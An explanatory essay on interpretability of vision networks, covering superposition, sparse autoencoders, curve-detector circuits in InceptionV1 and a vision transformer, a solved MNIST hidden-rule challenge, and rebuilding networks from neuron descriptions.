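Neuron 1 gives 0.7 for both the car and the partly hidden dog, so its output alone can't distinguish them. The two neurons together can, because neuron 2 is active for the car but not the dog. The car detector uses both neurons and correctly does not respond to dogs or snow when they appear separately. But a dog in the snow gives (1, 1), which is the car pattern at 1.43 times its normal strength, and the detector responds 2.5 times as strongly as it does to a real car.

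How much this matters depends on how often dogs and snow appear together. If 5 per cent of photographs show a dog, 2 per cent show snow, and the two are independent, then both appear in only 0.1 per cent. The network can detect cars and make this error only in those photographs. If dogs and snow each appeared in half of all photographs, again independently, the error would affect a quarter of them, and it would be better for the layer not to represent cars. Training reduces the average error, so it should favour overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

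Larger layers have room for many more features. If each feature uses ten out of 512 neurons, chosen at random, only about 18 per cent of pairs of features share a neuron. The layer could store many more than 512 features in this way, provided that few of them are present at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

If superposition is real, a researcher who wants the features has to work backwards from the activations without knowing the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that attempts this. It rewrites the layer's activations x at one image position as

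x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

where d_i is the pattern, or direction, that belongs to feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many features as neurons, but only a few may be active at once. In a common version called TopK, the two halves of the autoencoder are

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc turns the activations into a score for each feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list of feature activations z. The columns of W_dec are the directions d_i, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An older version has no fixed limit and instead adds a penalty for activity, so that training minimizes

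‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

with a larger λ allowing less activity.

When the same activations can be written in more than one way, the penalty favours the one with the smallest total activity. In the example above, the car photograph gives (0.7, 0.7), which is either one car or 0.7 of a dog plus 0.7 of snow. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activities add up to 1 for the car and 1.4 for the dog plus snow, so the penalty favours the car. The same rule gives the wrong answer for the dog in the snow, because 1.43 cars have a smaller total than one dog plus one snow, which add up to 2. The autoencoder can't correct this error, because the layer's activations are the same for a dog in the snow as for 1.43 cars.

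The autoencoder learns which directions to use, starting with random weights and improving them over millions or billions of recorded activations. If most of the activations lie along three lines, as they would in the example, directions along those lines give the lowest total. The resulting features are unlabelled, so someone still has to work out what activates each one, using the same methods as for neurons.

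### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network that the Circuits thread had studied neuron by neuron. She trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, using about five billion activations for each and two to eight times as many features as neurons. Most positions in a photograph, such as those showing plain background, give only small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often.

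The curve detectors were a good test because researchers already knew how these neurons behaved. Their tuning curves left gaps at some orientations. Gorton tested the features on drawn curves of varying orientation and radius, and found that some closely matched the known neurons while others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network apparently represents curves at those orientations too, but only as patterns over several neurons, so a team could have described every neuron correctly and still missed them.

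Some neurons that had been hard to describe also became clearer. The Circuits researchers could not categorize neuron 44 in one of the earliest layers. The autoencoder split it into features for colour contrast, complex striped patterns and changes in brightness in various directions. Neuron 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, but more strongly when one side is fur. It seems to combine a general boundary feature with one for fur boundaries at the same orientation.

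Neuron 359 in the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its activation came mainly from three features: one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake by the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a larger penalty λ. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Someone who had trained only the original autoencoder might have reported the double-curve feature as part of the network.

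Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples without measuring how common such cases are. In layers 3a and 3b, she trained the autoencoders on only one branch, the neurons with one particular filter size. Later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches, so these autoencoders must have missed some of what the layers contain.

### Comparing neurons with other directions

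Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found directions using principal components, a much older technique than sparse autoencoders. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Each later one is at right angles to those before it and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

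In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the first 42 components account for 80 per cent of the variation, as much as the 2,782 most variable neurons. In most layers, removing the top components lowered accuracy more than removing the top neurons. Dey and colleagues also showed 22 people image patches arranged in order along a component or neuron, next to a shuffled version, and asked them to pick the version with a coherent progression from left to right. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

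The comparison of 42 with 2,782 is fairly weak evidence, because principal components are chosen to maximize this measure. They also can't undo superposition, since a layer never has more principal components than neurons. If dogs, snow and cars are equally common in the two-neuron example and never appear together, the first component is "dog minus snow". It accounts for 95 per cent of the variation, yet none of the three features lies along it, and a car gives a value of zero. The user study is better evidence, but it only shows that people can see an order in the images, not that they know what the component represents.

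*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the most extensive interpretability ratings for vision transformers. The team trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three transformers: CLIP's image network, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images. For each layer, raters saw 640 visualizations, a random mix of neurons and autoencoder features, without knowing which were which. They gave 1 if they could interpret a visualization, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if they could not. Both the researchers and 16 people without experience in the field rated features higher than neurons in every layer.

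Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features stood for things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point, which raters had to work hard to recognize. A high rating doesn't mean the interpretation is correct, because the raters didn't have to use it to predict anything. In the clicking experiment by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about the model on which they did worst.

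Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, did ask people to predict. As in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the 481 participants chose between two new images, either for neurons or for directions. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorization, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative numbers. The team preferred this method to sparse autoencoders because activations after ReLU are never negative and because the results of sparse autoencoders depend heavily on their settings.

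| Network and version of the task | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched contrast images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrast images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched version takes the contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones. This makes it harder to answer by elimination, though the team found by inspection that it was still sometimes possible. The directions were also about as important to the network's output as the neurons, or slightly more important in VGG16.

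ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when compared by their neurons, but ResNet-50 was more interpretable when they were compared by directions. Zimmermann and colleagues used neurons when they found that larger networks are no easier to interpret, so they may have missed some differences between networks.

An advantage of four to nine percentage points is real but modest, and part of it may come from the procedure. For each neuron, the team took the 300 images that activate it most, looked for ten directions in the layer's activations for them, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. Splitting 300 images ten ways is likely to produce more uniform groups even if the network doesn't treat those groups separately. The team recommends repeating the experiment with directions found from all of a layer's activations.

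To explain the difference between the networks, the team measured how far each direction d is from being a single neuron, using

(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. In the two-neuron example, dog scores 1 because it uses one neuron, and car scores 0 because it uses both equally. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. The 2024 paper takes this as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet-50, while the abstract that Colin and colleagues published in 2026 says only that ResNet-50's representations are more distributed and *potentially* more superposed. The cautious wording is better. A layer could spread each feature over many neurons and still have no more features than neurons.

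In the test by Bau and colleagues, individual neurons still matched nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of neurons did, so they are not arbitrary.

### One curve feature or many

Sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a single direction, which can be more or less active but doesn't vary in any other way. A curve's orientation doesn't fit this description well, because it changes continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn. In the simplest case, the activations for equally strong curves at different orientations would form a circle.

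Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore use blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on and off together. Their block-sparse featurizers reconstruct the activations as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of numbers, one per direction. Two of their three versions keep only the k blocks whose z_g is longest. The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which variant of the feature it is.

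A block with two directions at right angles stores a curve at 30 degrees with strength 2 as (2 cos 30°, 2 sin 30°), or about (1.73, 1.00). These two numbers are enough to calculate the curve's strength and angle. A sparse autoencoder with one direction at 0 degrees and another at 60 degrees would need about 1.15 of each, so the single curve in the picture would appear as two weaker curve features.

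Fel and colleagues found this kind of splitting in InceptionV1. Sparse autoencoder features filled most of the gaps between the curve neurons, but both kinds of unit divided the circle of orientations into separate pieces. A single block was active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle. They attribute the separate curve features to the autoencoder rather than the network.

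The block could use up to 16 dimensions, more than a simple circle needs. To find out how it used them, the team showed it drawn curves at all orientations and split its response into repeating components, as one would split a sound into a basic tone and overtones:

| Repeats per full turn | Share of the variation | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | All orientations |
| 2 | 18% | Orientations, but not a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees |
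| 3 | 12% | Orientations, but not a curve from the same curve turned by 120 degrees |
| All others | 11% | Finer differences |

The second component may explain why some families of curve neurons in the Circuits thread responded the same way after half a turn. According to Fel and colleagues, these neurons read the component that repeats twice. If double-curve neurons like number 359 belong to this group, then what Gorton treated as a mixture of two features could also be a single component of a larger feature.

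This account doesn't show that the network uses orientation as a single feature. The activations of ten neurons with overlapping, bell-shaped tuning curves would also trace out a smooth loop as a curve in the image rotates, and most of the variation in a smooth loop comes from its lowest-frequency components. The experiment describes how activations change with orientation, but whether later layers use the whole loop or only separate pieces of it depends on their weights.

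Fel and colleagues have two other arguments for blocks. One is a test on artificial data built by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes. On average, the three block methods recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, while a sparse autoencoder recovered 53 per cent. But the data followed the assumption behind block methods, so the test shows only that they work when that assumption is true, and it may not be true of real networks.

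The other argument comes from compression. A good set of parts should let us record a layer's activations in few bits. Some of those bits list which parts are active. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and ten active blocks, the list takes about 78 bits, while listing 30 active features out of 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks also need numbers for the position within each active block, and both methods have to store their directions and whatever the reconstruction leaves out. With all of this counted, recording the activations of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision transformer, took fewer bits with blocks than with single directions. Blocks of two to four directions took the fewest. When blocks were allowed up to 16 directions, they still used only about three on average. This argument doesn't depend on artificial data, but a shorter record isn't necessarily closer to how the network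 computes.

### Whether the parts have to be unique

If the activations for a feature form a circle, a sparse autoencoder has no single correct set of directions to learn. Eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart cover the circle, and so do the same eight rotated by 20 degrees. If every orientation is equally common, both sets have the same average reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, so the random starting weights determine which one training finds.

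Researchers have reported such differences mainly for language models. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded that these methods don't find canonical units. For vision, Gorton's double-curve feature is a direct example of how the settings change the result. There is no agreed way to choose the settings, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes for vision transformers. That paper accepts autoencoders that leave less than 15 per cent of the activations unexplained, but a suitable threshold depends on what the network is for. When Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations, classification hardly suffered until about 20 per cent of the variation was gone, but depth estimation could lose only about 10 per cent and stay close to full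 accuracy.

A defender of features can reply that a unit doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A map can give a town's position as kilometres east and north or as a distance and a compass bearing, and a traveller will arrive with either. By this standard, features do well. The 2025 transformer study selected small sets of neurons or features that were supposed to account for the network's score for a class, and measured how much of the score remained when only the selected ones kept their activations. Averaged over sets of different sizes, these were the best results for each unit:

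| Network | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on labelled images | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Each feature is a pattern that can involve every neuron in the layer, so a hundred features can carry more information than a hundred neurons. Even so, a set this small that preserves most of the score is useful for following the computation, and it is the starting point for replacement networks made of features. The set would still be useful if another training run produced a different one that worked equally well.

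The reply is convincing as long as nobody treats the features as an inventory of the network. InceptionV1 has a fixed list of around 10,000 neurons, so everyone can agree on when Olah's first step, understanding them all, is complete. Two teams that used features could both finish with different lists, and they would have to test which list better predicts what the network does.

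## Reading a neuron from its weights and writing those weights by hand

The second step of Olah's plan is to understand the weights between neurons. Once researchers have described the neurons on both sides, they can often read from the weights how the earlier neurons produce the later one's activation. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, researchers also wrote a new set of weights by hand.

### Weights between named neurons

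The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) choose one input neuron and one output neuron, which leaves a small grid of positive and negative numbers. The grid shows where activity in the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one. They label both neurons, usually with a feature visualization.

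Interpreting a neuron from its weights depends on labeling its input neurons correctly. If a "window" neuron responds to any dark, glossy rectangle, a neuron that adds up windows and wheels actually detects dark, glossy rectangles and wheels. Examining that neuron's weights would not reveal the mistake.

Voss and colleagues examined the weights of InceptionV1's car detector, a neuron in the mid-to-late layer 4c. They took all the weights at one offset, treated them as a direction in the layer below and synthesized an image for that direction, then did the same for every other offset. The result is a grid of small pictures with window features above wheel features, which suggests that the arrangement matters and that a picture with the wheels on top should activate the neuron less. Photographs of cars suggest that the neuron responds to cars, but they can't show whether the arrangement matters,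 because almost all of them have the windows above the wheels.

This kind of grid has only one picture per offset, so according to Voss and colleagues, it fails when a position responds to several very different things.

Reading forwards from the car detector is harder. Because of superposition, its signal goes to several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. A strong positive connection from "car" to "dog" looks like a mistake until the reader learns that the second neuron also responds to cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that single connection stands for 25 that nobody can consider separately.

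The number of weights is another difficulty. Voss and colleagues generally examine only the largest ones, and they say they don't know how much the many small ones matter. The small ones could matter a lot. If a hundred input neurons each have an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02, together they add 2 to the total, more than the 1.7 that the edge filter in the first section gave for a strong edge.

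Compressing the weights into a few factors can shorten the list. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. Two factors, one for fine patterns and one for smooth areas, account for much of the input to a whole group of these detectors. But a factor can mix unrelated features, and if every neuron has its own factors, the explanations no longer combine into an explanation of the network.

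### A curve from three lines

A made-up example shows how weights can detect a curve. Suppose a layer has three neurons that detect short lines at −30, 0 and +30 degrees, where a positive angle means that the line rises to the right. A curve neuron in the next layer takes input from them at three positions, side by side. It has a bias of −1.5 and these weights:

| Input neuron | Left | Middle | Right |
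|---|---|---|---|
| Line at −30° | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Line at 0° | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Line at +30° | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The positive weights follow a shallow bowl that falls, levels out and rises. The negative weights are for the opposite tilt at each end. If each line detector gives 1 when its line is present and 0 otherwise, the curve neuron responds as follows:

| Drawing | Total before ReLU | Activation |
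|---|---|---|
| Matching arc (bowl) | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight horizontal line | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Reversed arc (arch) | −1 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 0 |
| Bowl with its left end hidden | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Texture with all three lines at every position | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The first three rows would have the same outputs without the negative weights, because the arch would then give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which ReLU also turns into zero. The negative weights matter for the texture, which would otherwise give 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, the same as a real bowl.

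The weights in InceptionV1 follow a similar pattern. Its curve detectors in layer 3b get much of their input from smaller, less precise curve detectors in layer 3a. Olah and colleagues show the 5-by-5 grid of weights between an early and a later curve detector with the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the curve, for a small piece of curve running in the right direction. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, as they are for the wrong tilts in the example.

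If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often larger on the side where the small curve fits the big one better. One would expect this if the description is right, and nobody would have thought to look for it in top-ranked photographs.

### Rotated copies of one pattern

To turn the bowl detector in the example into an arch detector, one only has to swap the left and right columns of its weights. An arch is a bowl turned by 180 degrees, and the weights turn with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found the same symmetry throughout the early layers of InceptionV1. They write it as

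W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are two neurons, W is the weight between them and T is a transformation such as a rotation. The weight between the rotated neurons equals the weight between the original ones. In the example, the weight from a +30° line on the right to the bowl detector is +1. Turned by 180 degrees, the line keeps its angle but moves to the left, and its weight to the arch detector is also +1.

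InceptionV1 learned this symmetry during training, whereas its engineers designed it to use the same filter at every position, as convolutional networks do. The ten curve detectors are one family of rotated copies, and the members of other families vary in colour or size. The symmetry is only approximate, since some families are missing a rotated copy. The curve detectors in the article's illustration were chosen for their clean weights and even spacing.

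Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, since they didn't try to tune it, but it still learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur that resembled the ones in InceptionV1. They regard this as a successful prediction, but it is a modest one because they built in the symmetry, so training determined only which features appeared.

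Symmetry greatly reduces the work of explaining a network. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, puts the reduction for the curve circuit at a factor of about 50. Symmetry helps much less deeper in the network. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, families of rotated neurons become less prominent than left-right pairs, such as neurons for dog snouts facing either way, and these pairs at best halve the number of explanations needed.

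### Connections that pass through other layers

Many of the connections researchers want to read aren't stored in the network as a single set of weights. The curve detectors sit in a branch that first compresses the layer below into a small number of channels, called a bottleneck, and then applies the 5-by-5 filter. The bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic because so much information passes through so few of them, so researchers skip them by multiplying the two sets of weights. If neuron A connects to a bottleneck neuron with a weight of 0.5, and that neuron connects to neuron B with a weight of 2, the expanded weight from A to B through that neuron is 1. With several bottleneck neurons, researchers add up the products.

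Expanded weights can show a simpler rule than the individual steps do. Neuron 208 in layer 3b responds to black and white at the centre of its view with colour around it. Its direct inputs are neurons that detect black and white on one side and colour on the other, at various angles. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that the neuron is in effect detecting an absence of colour in the centre.

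The calculation ignores the ReLU in between, which is sometimes the most important part. Take a neuron that detects the boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, whichever side the pattern is on. Let l and r be the amounts of fine pattern on the left and right. The network can calculate

boundary = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

The result is 1 when a pattern is on the left only (l = 1, r = 0) or on the right only, and 0 when the same pattern is on both sides. But the expanded weight from l is +1 through the first term and −1 through the second, which sum to zero. Someone who read only the expanded weights would conclude that fine patterns have no effect on the neuron. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in neuron 345 of layer 3b, a real boundary detector.

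They suggest looking at the gradient for particular images instead. In the example, raising l increases the output when the pattern is on the left and lowers it when the pattern is on the right, so a single number can't describe the connection. An explanation of the neuron has to include both cases.

### From colour contrast to curves

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) combined these techniques to trace the ten curve detectors back to the pixels. An earlier article, *Curve Detectors*, had measured the detectors' tuning curves and established how they behave. *Curve Circuits* examined how the weights produce that behaviour.

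The group took each neuron in turn and drew a grid of its largest weights from earlier layers, with a visualization for each input. As Rabiza describes the procedure, they used these grids to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families, then drew a diagram of which families feed into which. Shah's summary gives the main line of that diagram:

1. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which are small striped filters that respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle.
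2. These combine into "proto-lines", which are rough line detectors.
3. Proto-lines combine into proper line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. Lines and early curves combine into the curve detectors of layer 3b.

Each family consists of rotated copies of roughly the same neuron. At each step from one family to the next, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the later family detects.

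Colour enters this sequence at the line detectors. Some neurons in the early layers respond to colour contrast, with one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show that a horizontal line detector has positive weights from neurons that detect a change of colour across the line, whatever the two hues are, and negative weights from neurons that detect a change of colour along it. A border between red and green can therefore help to activate a line detector, and through it a curve detector, even if both sides are equally bright. This helps explain why changing the colour of a drawn curve made little difference in the tuning experiments.

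Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of the curve detectors that anything unrelated to curves also activates these neurons. But the account leaves out many smaller weights whose role they say they don't understand.

### Writing the weights by hand

The group then tested its account by using it to write a network by hand. Chris Olah wrote the first version, and Nick Cammarata expanded it for the article. Olah calls it a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for a program written from a description of the original rather than from its code. According to Shah, one author set the weights without looking at the original network. The Python program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons.

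The program could be short because the circuit is regular. For instance, the rule for building curves from lines is to put positive weights along the curve for lines tangent to it, and negative weights for lines with the wrong orientation. A loop can apply the same rule at every angle. Shah estimates that this regularity reduces what needs explaining by a factor of 50, which would leave only about 1,000 numbers.

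Cammarata and colleagues showed both networks the same drawn curves and report that their artificial curve neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. They also used feature visualization on the handwritten network. Since a person chose every weight in that network, the similarities can't come from training it to imitate the original.

The handwritten detectors mainly lack robustness. Shah notes that they don't cope with colours and textures as the originals do. Their shape rules work, but they seem to lack much of what helps the natural neurons find a curve in a photograph, where it may be the edge of a striped cup against a patterned tablecloth. Cammarata studied, among other things, how shape-detecting neurons take in more texture information from one layer to the next, so the group knew that this machinery existed.

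Drawn curves are also the easiest test for such a network. They have a clear outline and no clutter, and the group already understood the responses to them best. The comparison doesn't show how well the handwritten neurons would predict the weak activations that are typical of photographs.

A stricter test would be to put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 and measure how well it still classifies photographs. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List*, the mechanistic interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls the curve studies a gold standard and says they end by substituting the artificial neurons into the circuit and comparing performance. Shah and Rabiza describe only a comparison of how the neurons respond. A good match on drawings would not show how well the network classifies photographs, because later layers receive activations from photographs and multiply them by weights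 that training adjusted to the original neurons, including their responses to texture.

### How much the handwritten circuit proves

The resemblance between the two sets of curve detectors is not enough to support Rabiza's conclusion that the group had analysed InceptionV1 correctly. An engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 could write a program that detects curves, perhaps by fitting circles to the edges in an image, and its responses to clean drawings might be similar too.

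The weights of InceptionV1 show that its curve detectors add up lines and smaller curves along the tangent. The weights alone don't show that this is enough to detect curves, since detection could also depend heavily on the long tail of small weights. The handwritten network has no such tail, beyond what was put in deliberately, and it still detects curves. So the weights that researchers could interpret in the original are sufficient for the basic behaviour. The other weights probably contribute to the rest, such as the handling of texture. This is less certain, because nobody added the texture connections to the handwritten network to see whether the difference between the two networks disappeared.

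In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls being able to write the weights by hand "a very high standard" for understanding a system. It is higher than the standards in the previous sections because a label can be vague, while writing a filter requires choosing a number for every entry.

He also says that studying small pieces gives researchers a firm basis for interpretability but has a drawback, which here is limited coverage. The 50,000 handwritten weights equal about 0.7 per cent of the 6.8 million in InceptionV1. They also belong to the part of the network where the method works best. The early layers are close to the pixels, most of their neurons have a clear role, and one explanation can cover many neurons that are rotated versions of one another. All of this is less true of the neurons that tell a hundred breeds of dog apart. Explaining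 the rest of the network at the same rate but without the factor of 50 would take far more work than the number of weights suggests.

Even for curves, a perfect copy of the ten neurons could miss the orientations that the layer represents only as patterns across several neurons.

### A similar circuit in a vision transformer

The curve circuit would be more useful if what researchers learned from it applied to networks other than InceptionV1. By 2020, Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they called their evidence that different networks learn the same things anecdotal. These are all convolutional networks, whereas a vision transformer combines image patches by attention, so there was less reason to expect the same circuit in one.

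*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve features in a transformer trained on labelled images. It looked for them among sparse autoencoder features, not neurons. Each curve feature in the second layer responds to a particular angle, and together they cover all of them. The team then traced feature 801 in layer 3, which responds to the upper half of a round shape. Counting the first layer as layer 0, the path was:

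| Layer | Features | Closest match in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Colour contrast | Colour contrast neurons |
| 1 | Lines (feature 299) | Line detectors |
| 2 | Curves (feature 579) | Early curve detectors |
| 3 | Upper-half curves (feature 801) | Curve detectors |

The final feature also gets direct input from line features, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do. The paper calls the two circuits mechanistically similar.

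The team didn't read this path from the weights. It estimated how much an earlier feature u contributes to the target m through an intermediate feature d:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the activation of feature 801 and u′ is the usual (median) activation of u. Suppose a line feature is 3 above its median, each unit of it raises a curve feature by 0.5, and each unit of that curve feature raises feature 801 by 2. The line feature then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to feature 801. The formula assumes these rates are constant, which is only approximately true in a network with nonlinear steps. The gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, and the team had to correct them to get reliable estimates.

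To keep the circuit small, the team averaged each feature over all the patches of the image. For curves, this removes the most important information. In the example with three lines, the bowl and the arch both contain one line at −30 degrees, one at 0 and one at +30. They differ only in where each line is, so an average over positions would be the same for both. The transformer must use the positions somehow, because feature 801 responds to the upper half of a round shape and not the lower half. If the lines lie in different patches, only attention can combine them, and the paper acknowledges that its method captures the role of attention only indirectly.

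The finding shows that the same kinds of features appear in the same order in a very different network, so a team starting on a new vision model would have a good idea of what to look for in its early layers. The finding is weaker evidence that the two networks combine the features in the same way. Nobody could use this circuit to fill in the weights of a transformer, as Olah did for InceptionV1.

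The transformer also differs from a convolutional network in its first layer. One feature there detects an L-shaped corner that fits neatly inside a patch but doesn't respond when the same corner falls across several patches. A convolutional filter has much less trouble with this because it slides over the image, so even features that look alike in the two networks may need different descriptions.

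### A small network with a hidden rule

The curve studies explain a small part of a large network in detail. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper challenged people to explain what an entire small network does. He trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, to sort the pictures into two classes by a rule he kept secret. Contestants got the network, the unlabelled pictures and one picture of a 1 as a clue, and were told that the rule was simple. The network agreed with the rule on 95.58 per cent of the test pictures.

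A team solved the challenge during a hackathon. They worked backwards from the output:

1. The last step is a weighted sum over 200 neurons for each class. Only the difference between the two class scores matters, so the team subtracted one set of weights from the other, leaving one number per neuron.
2. They plotted the activations of the 200 neurons along their first two principal components. The pictures formed a V, with class 0 near the corner and class 1 along both arms.
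3. They made a feature visualization for each of the 200 neurons. Many of these looked like a 1, and many others like the negative of a 1.
4. They put the clue on the plot and found it at the very end of one arm. Its negative lay along the other.

This suggested that the rule depends on how much a picture resembles the clue. After some trial and error, the team settled on the score

s = Σ image(p) · (clue(p) − 0.5)

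where the sum runs over all pixels p. Ink in the same place as the 1 raises the score, and ink anywhere else lowers it. A picture belongs to class 0 if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 if it lies outside that range. Class 1 therefore contains about 17,000 pictures that are most like the 1 and about 14,000 that are most like its negative, while the 29,000 in between form class 0. The rule gave the same answer as the network for 96.2 per cent of pictures, and Casper confirmed that it was correct.

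A rule that gives the right answers could still be wrong about how the network gets them, so the team also tested its account of the 200 neurons. It had identified 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect the negative and 121 that do nothing. The team first tried setting the detectors to zero, which failed because the detectors for the negative lower the score for class 1 even when nothing activates them. Without that effect, the network put almost every picture in class 1. The team then switched detectors off by setting each to the lowest value it takes on any picture. For pictures resembling the negative, switching off the detectors for the negative reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while switching off the detectors for the 1 made hardly any difference. For pictures resembling the 1, the effects were reversed.

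In the last test, the team replaced the activations of all 200 neurons at once. Each new activation came from a different picture that, by the team's account, should make no difference. This could be any picture for a neuron that does nothing, but it had to be one with a similar score s for an active detector. If the account had missed something important, many of the answers should have changed. When the scores differed by no more than about 1 per cent, 93 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

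This result is much more complete than the curve circuit in one respect, because it covers everything the network outputs and every neuron in its last hidden layer. But the challenge guaranteed that a short rule existed and provided a picture central to that rule. Nobody has such a guarantee for a network trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of object, where the labels came from people rather than a formula.

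The rule also describes the task better than it describes the network. The network disagrees with Casper's rule on more than 4 per cent of the test pictures, and those errors are part of what it computes. A program that applied the correct rule would classify the pictures better than the network does, but it would not reproduce the errors. Predicting them requires knowing how the earlier layers calculate the resemblance to a 1 and where that calculation goes wrong. The team's analysis starts at the 200 neurons and does not cover the convolutional weights in those earlier layers.

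## Replacing neurons with their descriptions

The handwritten curve circuit covers less than 1 per cent of InceptionV1's weights. A faster way to rebuild a network would be to replace each neuron with a model that works only from the neuron's description. The forum proposal mentioned in the first section would rebuild an entire network this way. Researchers have tested smaller versions, replacing either one neuron at a time or the last few layers.

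### A network assembled from descriptions

Once the developers have descriptions of the original network's components, such as neurons or circuits, and have rewritten any they dislike, they build the new network in four steps:

1. People do the job in each description on a set of examples. For an early component, they might mark which regions of an image contain edges. For a later one, they might get the locations of windows, wheels and car bodies and mark where a car is likely to be.
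2. For each component, a small network learns to imitate these answers.
3. The developers connect the small networks in the same way as the original components.
4. One large network learns to imitate the whole assembly, because running thousands of separate networks is slow. Engineers call this distillation.

Step 2 assumes that a network trained on people's answers will answer as they would on new examples of the same kind. To save human labour, the developers could train one general imitator that can follow any description.

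The proposal's vision example uses existing models instead of human answers. An image-text model such as CLIP replaces every neuron in one early layer, detecting whether the photograph contains each neuron's feature. In each later layer, a language model such as GPT-3 replaces each neuron. It takes the answers from the layer below as input and outputs whether that neuron's feature is present. For the car detector, the input might be that the photograph contains windows and wheels but no fur, and the output would be that there is a car.

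The proposal's author doesn't expect this example to work as it stands. Descriptions of neurons aren't good enough, both models would need extra training for such an unusual task, and the cost would be enormous. The answers also leave out *where* each feature is. InceptionV1's car detector responds to windows above wheels, but a model given only a list of features could mistake a bicycle leaning against a house for a car. Much better language models than GPT-3 now exist, but they can't recover locations missing from their input.

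Building a network from descriptions of neurons is claimed to make mistakes in those descriptions less dangerous. When developers only inspect a trained network, a wrong description can lead them to miss dangerous behaviour. A new network built from the same description behaves as described, so the mistake should reduce its performance rather than its safety.

This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, lost performance reveals a mistake only if the tests include enough images for which the component matters, such as bedrooms for AlexNet's bed neuron. Second, distillation produces the final network, so training sets its weights and no description covers them. The developers can still run the slow assembly on any example they want to check, but they have to think of the example first.

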